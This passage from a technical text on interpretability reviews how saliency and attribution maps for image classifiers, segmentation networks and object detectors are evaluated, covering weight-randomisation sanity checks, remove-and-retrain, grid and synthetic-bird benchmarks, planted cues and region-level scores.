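Overlap with an annotation has a different problem because it depends on both the network and the map. For the classifier that recognises a car by the road, an accurate map would overlap poorly with an annotation of the car. Separating the map's accuracy from the network's behaviour requires an experiment in which the researcher already knows something about the right answer.

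### Randomising the network's weights

A map should at least depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and recomputing the map after each step. They also randomised single layers on their own. If the map stays the same throughout, it cannot reflect what the network learned in training.

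The gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backprop maps hardly did. Guided Backprop computes a gradient but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU unit on the way back to the input. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, also failed.

In a second check, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of those labels. The networks were no more accurate than chance on new images, but Guided Backprop still assigned positive attribution to most of a handwritten digit, which a reader could easily mistake for a sensible explanation.

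The results for Integrated Gradients and input times gradient were mixed. The outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the ranking of positions by absolute credit stayed similar to the original. When the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, so a black pixel with a value of 0 gets no credit whatever the weights are. This is correct for a black baseline, since replacing black with black changes nothing in any network. But it means a digit-shaped map can come from the digit's shape alone.

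Passing the test is much weaker evidence than failing it. For the model $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ with both inputs equal to 1, suppose a faulty method computes the right credits and then swaps them. It outputs (1, 3) with trained weights of 3 and 1, and (2, −0.5) with random weights of −0.5 and 2. The map changes completely, so the method passes, even though it credits the wrong position both times. Grad-CAM also passes, but it highlighted animals that Taimeskhanov and colleagues had placed where their network could not use them.

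Some papers conclude more from a pass than this. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) found that randomising the weights changed its maps and took this to suggest that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The swapped map would also have passed this test. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method passed, so the test did not help in choosing between them. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tested that leave the gradient calculation unmodified respond to random weights, so we should expect such methods to pass anyway.

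### Removing pixels and retraining

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", is an attempt to fix deletion tests. A network may do badly on an image full of grey holes only because it has never seen one. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, therefore trained new networks on images with the holes already in them:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
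2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, from 10% to 90% of each image, with the mean colour.
3. Train five new networks from scratch on the altered training images.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. A larger drop counts in favour of the map.

When Hooker and colleagues removed 90% of ImageNet pixels at random, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. Networks retrained on such images reached 63.53%, so most of the original drop did not come from a lack of usable information. However, retraining both accustoms the network to grey pixels and lets it learn clues that the original one never used.

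ROAR is a poor test of what the original network relied on, because the retrained network can learn from regions the original ignored. Suppose the lung in an X-ray reveals the diagnosis 95% of the time and a label in the corner reveals it 80% of the time, but a network has learned to use only the label. The faithful map highlights the corner. If researchers remove the corner and retrain, the new network can learn from the lung and reach 95% accuracy. If they instead remove the lung, which an unfaithful map highlights, the new network reaches only 80%. ROAR ranks the unfaithful map higher because it scores maps by how far accuracy falls after retraining.

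*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains that the attainable accuracy depends on how much the altered images reveal about their classes (their mutual information). The original network affects this only through the map. *GANMEX* (2020) likewise describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds a dataset's key features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they evaluate is not the one they explained, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a clue is removed.

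Their own demonstration on artificial data shows the difference. Each example had 16 features,

$$x = \frac{a z}{10} + d\,\eta + \frac{\epsilon}{10},$$

where the sign of $z$ was the answer, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$ were noise, and the fixed vector $a$ was nonzero only for the first four features. Hooker and colleagues counted the other twelve as uninformative. Removing those twelve first made the original linear model fail quickly but did not affect the retrained ones, and they took this as a success for ROAR.

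But all 16 features contain the noise $\eta$, which is typically about ten times as strong as the signal. The best linear model generally uses the twelve "uninformative" features to subtract this noise, so they are suppressor variables, like the corner of the X-ray that recorded the film's exposure. The original model used them, so it failed when they were removed. The retrained models did not need them because they could cancel the noise using only the four informative features. ROAR correctly identified where the information about $z$ was, and the test without retraining correctly identified what the original model depended on.

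In ROAR's best-known result on three image collections, removing the pixels ranked highest by gradients, Integrated Gradients or Guided Backprop reduced accuracy less than removing random pixels did. Removing the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad-Squared or VarGrad reduced accuracy far more than random removal did. Both methods combine gradients from 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients, and VarGrad takes their variance.

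Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. A network can often fill in a missing pixel from its neighbours, so scattered removal destroys little information. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) provides some support for this explanation. Its method did slightly worse than Grad-CAM on ROAR, but smoothing its maps made the results similar. A poor ROAR score for single pixels is therefore only weak evidence that a map gives the wrong total credit to a region such as a lung.

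*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) notes that a retrained network can also get information from the positions of the missing pixels, for example when they form the shape of a bird. Some later variants reduce the computation needed for retraining. One of them, Eval-X, described in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024), trains a substitute network on images in which each pixel is masked with probability one half, but this is still a different network from the one that produced the original score.

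### Grids with severed connections

Researchers can keep the original weights and control which parts of the input reach the output. Rao, Böhle and Schiele did this in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) with grids of four photographs. They chose photographs that the network had classified with at least 99% confidence and compared three arrangements:

- In *GridPG*, an existing test also called the Grid Pointing Game, the network processes the whole grid and averages its class scores over all positions. The four photographs show different classes, and the credit for a class should fall on its own photograph.
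- In *DiFull*, each photograph goes through the convolutional layers separately and has its own output. The other three photographs cannot affect that output.
- In *DiPart*, the whole grid goes through the convolutional layers together, but each output averages only the positions above its own photograph. Pixels just across the border can still affect it, because receptive fields overlap.

The score for photograph $i$ is its share of the positive credit $A^+$:

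$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}.$$

A uniform map scores 0.25 and a perfect map scores 1. Only DiFull guarantees that credit outside the target photograph is wrong. In one GridPG example, the grid contained two breeds of dog, and covering one dog changed the score for the other's breed. Crediting the covered dog for that score was therefore faithful, but GridPG would still penalise it.

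For DiFull and DiPart, Rao and colleagues placed photographs of the same class in the top-left and bottom-right corners and explained the top-left output. A method that merely highlights anything resembling the class would credit both. They tested each method at several depths in two convolutional networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, and reported the scores as box plots. In words, the main results were:

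| Method | GridPG, explained from the input | GridPG, explained from the last convolutional layer | DiFull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, input × gradient | Poor | Very good | Near perfect at all depths |
| Grad-CAM | Worse than uniform | Very good | Worse than on GridPG |
| Occlusion | Good for about half the grids | Good | Near perfect at the input, slightly lower deeper in |
| RISE | Poor | Poor | Poor |

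Grad-CAM credited both copies of the repeated class because it uses one weight per channel for the whole grid. RISE credited disconnected photographs because its random masks often left parts of them visible together with parts of the target. The results for DiPart were very similar to those for DiFull.

The difference between the two GridPG columns affects many published comparisons. Grad-CAM normally explains only the layers after the last feature map, while Integrated Gradients explains the entire network. When Rao and colleagues applied both methods to the last feature map, the two performed about equally well. Much of Grad-CAM's apparent advantage therefore came from the easier task of explaining fewer layers.

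Rao and colleagues also blurred the pixel maps, which is close to adding up credit over small regions. On VGG11, Integrated Gradients with a wide enough blur scored better on GridPG than Grad-CAM, even though it explained the whole network. Blurring input times gradient also helped on VGG11, but not on ResNet-18. They suspected batch normalisation, which centres the values inside a network and so makes the signs of individual contributions nearly arbitrary. The benefit also disappeared on a VGG11 with batch normalisation. So whether noisy pixel credits add up to a useful regional total can depend on a detail of the architecture.

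Methods that use each position's own gradient, such as Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, get near-perfect DiFull scores automatically, because the gradient at every position in a disconnected photograph is exactly zero. A map that spread credit evenly over every pixel of the target photograph would also score 1, without revealing which part of the photograph mattered. The same three researchers call a good DiFull score necessary but not sufficient in *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023), which extends the work to seven networks.

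Layer-wise relevance propagation scored well at every depth under one choice of its rules. According to the extension, however, some of these rules can produce very different maps for two networks that compute the same function, and can give a lot of credit to pixels with no influence in a specially constructed network. The good scores therefore hold only for particular networks and settings.

### Birds with removable parts

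DiFull establishes where credit must be zero, but not how to divide it among the regions that matter. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) addresses this with computer-generated birds. Each of the 50 species has its own combination of beak, eyes, wings, feet and tail, with each part chosen from a small set of designs. A program can redraw the same scene without the tail, for example, so there is no gap to fill with a grey patch or inpainting.

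Hesse and colleagues also included birds with missing parts in the training images. If three species match the parts that remain, the training target gives each a probability of one third. This training largely removes missingness bias, but the results apply only to networks trained in this way.

To test a map, they add up the credit inside each part and compare the totals with the fall in the species' logit when the program removes that part. The *single deletion* score is

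$$\mathrm{SD} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho_n,$$

where $\rho_n$ is the rank correlation between the two lists for image $n$. A perfect ranking scores 1, a reversed one 0, and random rankings average 0.5. If the true order is beak, wings, tail, eyes, feet and the map swaps the first two, the correlation is 0.9 and the score 0.95.

Hesse and colleagues tested 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods, and all of them were weak on single deletion. The methods tended to find the important parts but could not reliably rank them. The order of the methods also changed between networks, with RISE and input-times-gradient swapping places, so a method that does well on one architecture may not do well on another. When single deletion was combined with the other tests, Integrated Gradients did best on average among the methods that work with any network.

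The design of the birds may explain part of the weakness. Hesse and colleagues drew 50 species at random from 2,592 possible combinations of parts. With so few species, the other four parts are usually enough to identify a bird without its tail. If the draws were uniform, this is true of about 86% of species, and of more when the missing part is a beak or an eye. The parts are redundant, as in the OR model, so removing one need not change an ideal network's answer. The ranking then depends on small differences in how a particular network adds up its evidence. Hesse and colleagues say that single deletion assumes a simplified model that handles each part separately, and that the real network need not work that way.

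Another of their tests uses the sets of parts that are enough to identify a species. A map gets full marks if the parts it highlights include any such set. If the beak and tail are enough to identify a species, and so are the wings and feet, a map that highlights the wings and feet gets full marks even when the network used the beak and tail. Researchers who know how the images were made can tell which parts a network could use, but they still need an intervention to find out which parts it does use.

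The birds also allow a test for scope mismatch. Hesse and colleagues pick two other species that each share two parts with the bird in the image, and the two pairs have no part in common. They explain the score of each species in turn, and the credit should move to the parts that belong to the species being explained. They use only images where removing those parts affects the matching score more, so the right answer is known for the network as well as for the picture.

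### Planted cues

Researchers can create a known answer in realistic images by planting a cue in them. For example, they might add a small watermark to most of the training X-rays with pneumonia and to few of the others. The watermark then helps predict pneumonia, so a network trained on these X-rays may learn to use it. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* uses a related idea, a trigger that makes a network give a chosen output.

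Before testing an attribution method, the researcher has to check that the network uses the planted watermark, because the network may still rely on the lungs. The check is to add and remove the watermark on test films and see whether the score changes. If adding it to a healthy film raises the pneumonia probability from 0.1 to 0.9, and removing it reverses the change, the watermark clearly can drive this score. A method whose attribution map leaves the watermark dark on those films fails to show a large effect.

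A good test also needs a network that has seen the watermark but does not use it. The researcher can train one on films where the watermark appears equally often with and without pneumonia, then confirm that adding the watermark does not change the score. Without this second network, a method that highlights any sharp-edged object, such as an edge detector, would appear excellent at finding watermarks.

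Watermarks are also an easy test because they are small, have clear boundaries and seldom interact with the anatomy around them. A method that finds them reliably may still do badly on a faint haze spread over both lungs, because the haze has no clear edge and each part of it repeats some of the evidence in the others.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' outlines

Studies of real chest X-rays have usually had to use an expert's outline as the right answer. The comparisons by Saporta and colleagues in 2021 and Chapagai and colleagues in 2026 are good evidence that heatmaps cannot replace a radiologist's outline of the disease, but they don't show whether the mismatch comes from the map or the network.

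Resolution alone can cause part of the mismatch. The grid cells in Chapagai and colleagues' network are 32 pixels wide. If a nodule fills a 16-pixel square inside one cell and the map highlights exactly that cell, the intersection over union is only 0.25. The score can therefore be low even when the network and the map both locate the nodule correctly.

The outlines would be more informative combined with a deletion test. A researcher could cover the outlined lesion, then separately cover an equally large area elsewhere in the lung as a control. If only covering the lesion lowers the score, and the heatmap is dark there, the heatmap fails to show a region that mattered. If covering the lesion changes nothing, the network may not have used it, or other evidence in the image may have been enough to maintain the score. Covering the lesion and the highlighted area together would help distinguish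 these two explanations.

Some medical studies from 2025 and 2026 intervene on the input, but the right answer is only partly known. GRAIL's faithfulness scores depended heavily on what replaced a region, and LAYER's effects may partly reflect the shape of the mask.

### From a passed test to a claim

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether its pneumonia network uses the label in the corner of the X-ray. Its engineers have tested an attribution method on planted labels of the same size and in the same place. The method highlighted the label in 90% of the networks that used it and in 20% of those that did not. If one network in ten uses such labels, then among 100 networks the method would correctly flag 9 and wrongly flag 18, so two out of three flags would be false alarms.

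To resolve the doubt, the engineers can cover the label so that the film looks unlabelled, cover a similar blank corner for comparison, and run both versions through the hospital's own network. If the score falls only when the label is covered, they can say that removing this label in this way lowers this network's score on films like these. The earlier test gives them a reason to use the same method to look for other labels of that kind. They would need a new test before trusting the method on a patch of haze in the lung, or on the same label after the hospital retrains the network.

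## Explaining one region of a structured output

A pneumonia classifier gives the hospital's engineers one score per film to test. A network that outlines the haze would instead label each pixel, and a doctor might ask why it outlined one particular patch. The network has no single output for that patch, so an analyst has to build a score for it before computing an attribution map.

### Building the score

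A segmentation network computes a logit $Y_j^c$ for every class $c$ at every output pixel $j$. A softmax at each pixel turns the logits into probabilities $p_j^c$, and the pixel gets the label of the most probable class. Let the output region $M$ be the pixels of one boat. Two common scores for it are the masked sum of the logits and the masked mean of the probabilities:

$$s_M = \sum_{j \in M} Y_j^c, \qquad \bar{p}_M = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} p_j^c.$$

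The mean probability lies between 0 and 1 whatever the size of the boat, so analysts can compare large objects with small ones. Unlike the sum of logits, it also depends on how "boat" scores relative to the other classes at each pixel.

The mask has to stay the same when the analyst hides part of the input. Suppose the boat covers 100 pixels, each with a "boat" probability of 0.9. With the hull hidden, 20 pixels stay at 0.9, while the other 80 fall to 0.1 and are labelled "water". The mean over the original 100 pixels is then 0.26. If the software redraws the mask around the pixels still labelled "boat", it averages over only those 20 and gets 0.9, the same score as before the hull was hidden.

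An object detector needs a different kind of score, because its output is a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence. When the analyst hides part of the image, the box of interest may move, change class or disappear. D-RISE, which Petsiuk and colleagues developed to extend RISE to detectors, measures how well the new list still matches the original detection:

$$s(x) = \max_i \; \mathrm{IoU}(b^*, b_i)\, \cos(P^*, P_i)\, O_i.$$

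Here $b^*$ and $P^*$ are the box and class probabilities of the original detection, $b_i$ and $P_i$ are those of box $i$ in the new list, and $O_i$ is the detector's confidence that box $i$ contains an object of any class. D-RISE draws random masks, as RISE does, and weights them by this score.

A product of this kind does not show why a detection got worse. Suppose a detector finds a bus with a confidence of 0.9. Hiding the wheels might shrink the box so that its overlap with the original is only 0.6, but leave the confidence at 0.9. Hiding the destination sign might leave the box unchanged but reduce the confidence to 0.54. The product is 0.54 in both cases. An analyst who says that the sign made the network recognise a bus should therefore also report overlap and confidence separately.

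For a weather model such as Microsoft's Aurora, which forecasts the weather on a global grid, the output region could be Europe and the score the mean temperature forecast there. On a grid of latitudes and longitudes, cells get narrower towards the poles, so the mean needs weights:

$$s_M = \frac{\sum_{j \in M} w_j Y_j}{\sum_{j \in M} w_j}, \qquad w_j = \cos(\text{latitude of } j).$$

A cell at 35 degrees north then counts about 2.4 times as much as one at 70 degrees. Without the weights, the score would overstate the influence of whatever affects Scandinavia.

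Even a correctly weighted mean can hide large effects. If a storm over the Atlantic raises the forecast for France by two degrees and lowers it by two degrees over an equally large part of Scandinavia, its effect on the mean is zero. An explanation of the forecast for France needs a mask that covers only France. It also needs a baseline with a physical meaning, such as the average weather for the date, because a temperature of zero kelvin never occurs.

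### Why Seg-Grad-CAM loses the position of the region

Once the score is a single number, it may seem that any attribution method will do. Vinogradova, Dibrov and Myers took this route in 2020 with Seg-Grad-CAM, which applies Grad-CAM to the masked sum. With $i$ for a cell of the feature map and $n$ for the number of cells, it computes

$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial s_M}{\partial A_i^k}, \qquad c_i = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \alpha_k A_i^k\Big).$$

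The mask enters these formulas only through the weights $\alpha_k$, and averaging over the cells removes nearly all the information about where the mask was. A simplified network makes this exact. Suppose a single convolution connects the feature map to an output grid of the same size, so that

$$Y_j^c = \sum_k \sum_i w_k(j - i)\, A_i^k.$$

The gradient of $Y_j^c$ at cell $i$ is $w_k(j-i)$, which is zero when the cell is too far from pixel $j$ for the filter to reach. The individual gradients therefore do show where the output pixel is. But their sum over all cells is $W_k = \sum_d w_k(d)$, which is the same for every output pixel except near the edges of the image. The channel weights for a region are

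$$\alpha_k = \frac{|M|}{n}\, W_k.$$

The maps for two regions of the same class can then differ only by the factor $|M|$, which disappears when the maps are rescaled for display. Seg-Grad-CAM draws the same heatmap for a boat on the left, a boat on the right and both boats together.

Real networks have nonlinear layers after the feature map, so two boats can get different channel weights and different heatmaps. But each heatmap still uses only one weight per channel, so if both boats activate a channel, the heatmap for either boat will credit both.

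Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau identified this problem in *Seg-XRes-CAM* (2023). They argue that the top left corner of an image is unlikely to affect the labels in the bottom right, so a map for the bottom right should not weight both corners equally. This assumption is reasonable for a network with small receptive fields, but it may not hold for UNETR, one of the three networks they used, because its transformer encoder lets information travel between any two patches. The averaging is a flaw either way, because the map cannot show whether the distant corner matters.

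Their solution keeps the gradients in place, as HiResCAM does, but lets the user smooth them first:

$$c_i = \max\Big(0, \sum_k \mathrm{Up}\Big[\mathrm{Pool}_{h \times w}\Big(\frac{\partial s_M}{\partial A^k}\Big)\Big]_i A_i^k\Big).$$

Pooling replaces the gradients in each window of $h \times w$ cells with their mean or maximum, and upsampling restores the original grid size. The method is equivalent to HiResCAM when the window is one cell, and to Seg-Grad-CAM when the window covers the whole grid and the pooling uses the mean.

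Take one channel with four cells in a row, all with an activation of 1, and a linear score with gradients 4, −2, 0 and 0. If upsampling copies each pooled value to every cell in its window, the credits before clipping are:

| Pooling | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, 2-cell window | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Maximum, 2-cell window | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
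| Mean, 4-cell window | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only the first row is correct for single cells. The mean over two cells gives the right total for the pair, but only because their activations are equal. The maximum gives the second cell a credit of 4, even though setting that cell to zero would raise the score by 2.

Hasany and colleagues nevertheless found that maximum pooling gave more reliable maps. Their evidence consists mainly of example maps for a point on a car, a bird, part of a stomach and part of a liver. In general, the Seg-Grad-CAM maps hardly reflected which region the user had chosen, while the Seg-XRes-CAM maps were closer to the chosen region and looked more like maps from RISE with 2,000 random masks.

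The agreement with RISE is weaker support than it looks, because the two methods explained different scores. For RISE, Hasany and colleagues weighted each mask by the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the region's labels before and after masking. If masking lowered the probability of "boat" from 0.99 to 0.55 at every pixel in a two-class network, the masked mean probability would fall by 0.44, but the Dice score would stay at 1 because no label would change.

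They also ran a small test of sufficiency, in which they kept only the part of a photograph where the rescaled map exceeded 0.2, ran the network again and computed the Dice score for the chosen region. In the two photographs they show, maximum pooling gave higher Dice scores than mean pooling, which failed completely in one case. But maximum pooling also kept more of the image, and almost any map could preserve the labels if it kept enough. A fair comparison would keep the same fraction of the image for every method.

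The Seg-XRes-CAM paper reports that the method's maps tend to be too fine to preserve the prediction, and suggests widening the highlighted areas afterwards. The user also has to choose the layer, the pooling type and the window size, so two analysts could get noticeably different maps for the same boat.

### Searching for the context that supports an object

Hoyer, Munoz and colleagues had asked in 2019 which surroundings influence the labels inside an object, in *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation*. Their method searches for a small visible part of the image that preserves the scores in $M$. In outline, it looks for the mask $m$ that minimises

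$$\lambda \lVert m \rVert_1 + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{j \in M} \max\big(0,\; Y_j^c(x) - Y_j^c(x_m)\big),$$

where $x_m$ is the image with only the positions in $m$ visible. The first term makes the visible area small, and the second is the average fall in the scores. To find the relevant context, the method always leaves the object itself visible and searches only among the pixels around it.

Hoyer and colleagues tested this on artificial images in which they had paired certain objects with certain backgrounds, and on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They report that the method could detect and locate such biases.

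An empty result means that the object alone was enough to preserve the scores against the chosen baseline. The network may still use the context, because the object and its surroundings may each be sufficient, like the two lungs in the OR model. An analyst can check this by covering the object and seeing whether the surroundings alone keep the label.

### Explaining one detected object

Detectors pose the same difficulty as segmentation networks when an image contains several objects of one class. ODAM takes the gradient of a single detection's score or box coordinate. It smooths the gradients over nearby cells instead of averaging them over the whole grid, so two people in one photograph can get separate maps. As with Seg-XRes-CAM, the result depends on the layer the user chooses.

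In *Interpreting Object-level Foundation Models via Visual Precision Search*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2024) designed Visual Precision Search for detectors that combine images with text. These include Grounding DINO, which finds objects that match a written description, and Florence-2, a multimodal language model that writes the class and coordinates of a box as text. The method avoids gradients, which they argue locate evidence poorly in such models because the image and text features mix.

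The method divides the image into about 100 superpixels and gives a set $S$ of them the score

$$F(S) = s(S) + 1 - s(V \setminus S), \qquad s(S) = \max_i \mathrm{IoU}(b^*, b_i)\, q_i,$$

where $V$ is the full set, $b^*$ is the target box and $q_i$ is the confidence that box $i$ contains the target class. EAGLE has a score of the same form for words and uses the same greedy search. Ranking 100 superpixels this way takes 10,100 model runs for one object.

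The search considers every candidate box, including those with low confidence, while the original D-RISE considers only confident ones. A partly hidden bus may still produce a correct box with a confidence of 0.2. If the software discards that box, the score is zero and the map doesn't show the evidence that produced the box.

If every added region raises $F$, and raises it by less as the set grows, a greedy search reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible $F$ for a set of a given size. Chen and colleagues prove that their score meets this condition for regions that contribute to the detection. But the condition fails for a detector that recognises a cat from the ears and muzzle together, or from the tail and paws together. Showing the ears adds nothing until the muzzle is visible, as with the two dogs on grass.

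The map's colouring also limits what a reader can conclude about a region. The first superpixel in the ranking gets the highest value. Each later superpixel gets the previous one's value minus the absolute change in $F$ that it causes when the search adds it. If five superpixels raise $F$ by 0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, their values after rescaling are 1, 0.27, 0.18, 0.09 and 0. The second superpixel contributed almost as much as the first but looks about a quarter as bright. The order of the superpixels is meaningful, but adding up their brightness within an input region does not give the region's contribution.

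Chen and colleagues used the annotated box and class as the target, not the box the detector drew. If the detector's box has a confidence of 0.9 and an overlap of 0.6 with the annotation, its score is the product, 0.54. Hiding pixels that shifted the box away from the object can raise that score. Those pixels are then counted as evidence against the annotated object, although they helped produce the box the detector drew. An explanation of why the detector drew that box needs to use it as the target.

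The annotated target is useful for studying mistakes where the detector did not produce the right box. For phrases that Grounding DINO had matched to the wrong object, the insertion score was 42.9% higher than with earlier methods. For correct detections on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, the method beat D-RISE by 23.7% on insertion and 6.7% on deletion. The gains for Florence-2 on COCO are less clear, because the paper's abstract gives 50.7% and its introduction gives 102.9%. As with EAGLE, these comparisons favour the method because its search maximises what the tests measure.

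### A benchmark for segmentation maps

Sakib, Aranya and colleagues used interventions to evaluate segmentation attribution methods, for which the usual evidence was still pictures of plausible heatmaps. Their paper, *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, appeared in the 2026 proceedings of the CVF workshop *How Do Vision Models Work?* The output score was the mean class probability inside the target mask. They tested three pretrained networks, DeepLabV3, FCN and LRASPP, on Pascal VOC and SBD, a closely related dataset that adds further annotations to VOC photographs.

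Two of their measures concern the location of the credited pixels. The *target deletion drop* is how much the target's score falls after masking highly credited pixels, and a larger drop is better. The *off-target drop* is the absolute change in that score after masking credited pixels outside the target, and a smaller change is better. They also measured insertion, running time, and the maps' stability under small perturbations.

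Their own method, Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA), combines a gradient map with the effects of masking whole regions. It strengthens the credit where both kinds of evidence agree, and falls back on the masking effects where the gradients are unstable. For a gradient map $g$ and masking effects $r$, both scaled from 0 to 1, a minimal rule with this behaviour would be

$$a_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\, r_i\,(1 + g_i).$$

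Under this rule, a region with $r = 0.4$ and $g = 0.2$ gets 0.24, while one with $r = 0.3$ and $g = 1$ gets 0.30. The fused map ranks the second region higher, although masking the first has the larger effect. Any fused score of this kind is neither a slope nor a deletion effect. It can be a good guide to which regions to test, but the test itself requires a separate run.

DEA had a larger target deletion drop than Seg-XRes-CAM in all 11 completed runs on SBD and all 6 on VOC. Region masking without any gradients scored higher still. The paper reports average drops of 0.453 on SBD and 0.522 on VOC with region masking, compared with 0.223 and 0.287 for gradients. All 17 runs used the same three networks, so the consistent result is only weak evidence about other architectures.

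Insertion gave a very different order. The average gains, where higher is better, were:

| Dataset | Seg-Grad-CAM | Seg-XRes-CAM | Region masking | DEA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBD | 0.281 | 0.226 | 0.097 | 0.114 |
| VOC | 0.123 | 0.060 | 0.031 | 0.074 |

Seg-Grad-CAM came first on both datasets, even though its formula nearly ignores the position of the target. Sakib and colleagues explain that broad maps do well on insertion even when they are less selective. But a broad map restores the surroundings along with the object, and the network may need them to recognise it. If so, part of Seg-Grad-CAM's advantage comes from real evidence outside the target. Restoring the object alone, and then with a ring of context, would show how much the context adds.

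The paper reports that DEA needs extra model runs for the masking, can miss parts of thin objects and weak boundaries, and sometimes highlights textured areas beside the target. It also reports a trade-off between faithfulness and stability across the methods, so the map that does best on deletion may change more when the image changes slightly.

### When the test resembles the method

Region masking leads on target deletion partly because the test repeats the method's own measurement, as it did for LAYER. DEA uses some of the same masking effects, so it shares this advantage over purely gradient-based methods.

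Still, masking a region is the right way to measure what happens when that region goes grey, and a gradient is only a substitute. For that purpose, region masking deserves its high score, even if the score is unsurprising. The objection applies to the broader conclusion that the method has found what the network relies on in ordinary photographs. The benchmark supports that conclusion only if region masking still scores well when the test hides regions in a different way from the method.

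The shape of the hidden area is especially important in segmentation, because a mask's outline can reveal which object was hidden. *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) warns that deleting content along segmentation masks can leak information. Its own test divides every image into the same patches, deletes one patch at a time and compares the drop in the logit with the attribution inside that patch. The networks it tests are trained to handle missing patches.

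A version for segmentation could compute the maps with superpixels and a grey fill, then test them with square patches and an inpainted fill. If region masking still outperformed Seg-XRes-CAM, the procedure shared by the method and the test would not be the main reason for its lead. If Seg-XRes-CAM did about as well, much of the gap in the published table would come from that shared procedure.

### Off-target credit as error or evidence

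The off-target drop has a more serious problem. Suppose a network gives the pixels of a boat a mean probability of 0.9. Hiding the hull lowers it to 0.3, hiding the water lowers it to 0.5 and hiding the sky changes nothing. Three maps spread their credit differently:

| Map | Hull | Water | Sky | Change after hiding credited off-target areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the deletion effects | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
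| Credits only the hull | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Credits the sky by mistake | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Since a smaller change is better, the only map that shows the network's use of the water gets the worst result, while the map that assigns credit to the irrelevant sky gets a perfect one. The measure penalises credit assigned outside the boat exactly when hiding the credited pixels changes the boat's score, which is when the credit is justified.

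One failure that Sakib and colleagues describe may be an example. They say textured areas near the target receive credit when masking repeatedly reinforces them. But masking reinforces an area only if hiding it changes the target's score. The highlighted texture may therefore be part of what the network uses or an effect of the artificial patch, and the map alone cannot show which.

The largest off-target result also has two possible explanations. Seg-XRes-CAM averaged 0.982 on VOC, mostly because of DeepLabV3, which scored about 2.565, compared with 0.265 for FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. (A mean probability cannot change by more than 1, so the published values must be relative to some other quantity.) DeepLabV3 combines features at several scales with a summary of the whole image, so its label for one object could well depend on distant pixels. Seg-XRes-CAM may have credited the wrong pixels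 on this network, or it may have found context that the network uses.

The best defence of the measure is that some users want to keep the context fixed. An engineer may already know that water helps the network recognise boats and only want to know whether the hull or the sail matters more. A map that assigns most of the credit to the water doesn't help with that. But the engineer can get a more direct answer than the measure gives by using only parts of the boat as regions and deleting each one with the water in place.

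Credit assigned outside an object is an error when someone uses the map as an outline, because an outline is supposed to show where the object is. Somani (2025), in *Rethinking Explainer Trust*, examined turning heatmaps into training masks for segmentation networks, and proposed measuring how much of the object the map covers and how much of the map falls outside it. Maps often highlight only part of an object, which may be all the evidence a classifier needed but makes a poor mask.

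In other applications, good predictions depend on evidence from outside the output region. A wind of 20 metres per second carries air about 1,700 kilometres in a day, so a forecast of tomorrow's weather in Europe should depend on today's weather over the Atlantic. If the attribution map for the European forecast highlighted only Europe, a meteorologist would have reason to doubt the map or the model. A benchmark that counted attribution to the Atlantic as leakage would give that map a high score.

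However, hiding the surroundings can lower the score even when the network does not use context, because a grey patch right beside a hull creates a new edge that can disrupt the labels along the boundary. An analyst can test for this by repeating the deletion with an inpainted patch, and by placing a grey patch of the same size beside the hull in an image whose surroundings are already plain. If the score falls by the same amount there, the network may not have used the water in the original image.

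Another test replaces the object and keeps its surroundings. *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* (Li, 2026) applies it to models that segment the object named in a text prompt. It pairs each photograph with a version in which a similar-looking object of another kind replaces the target and the rest of the scene stays the same. If the model still outlines the named object after it has been removed, something other than that object must have supported the answer. This could be the scene, the words of the prompt or the resemblance between the two objects, so an analyst also needs to vary the scene to find out whether it contributed.

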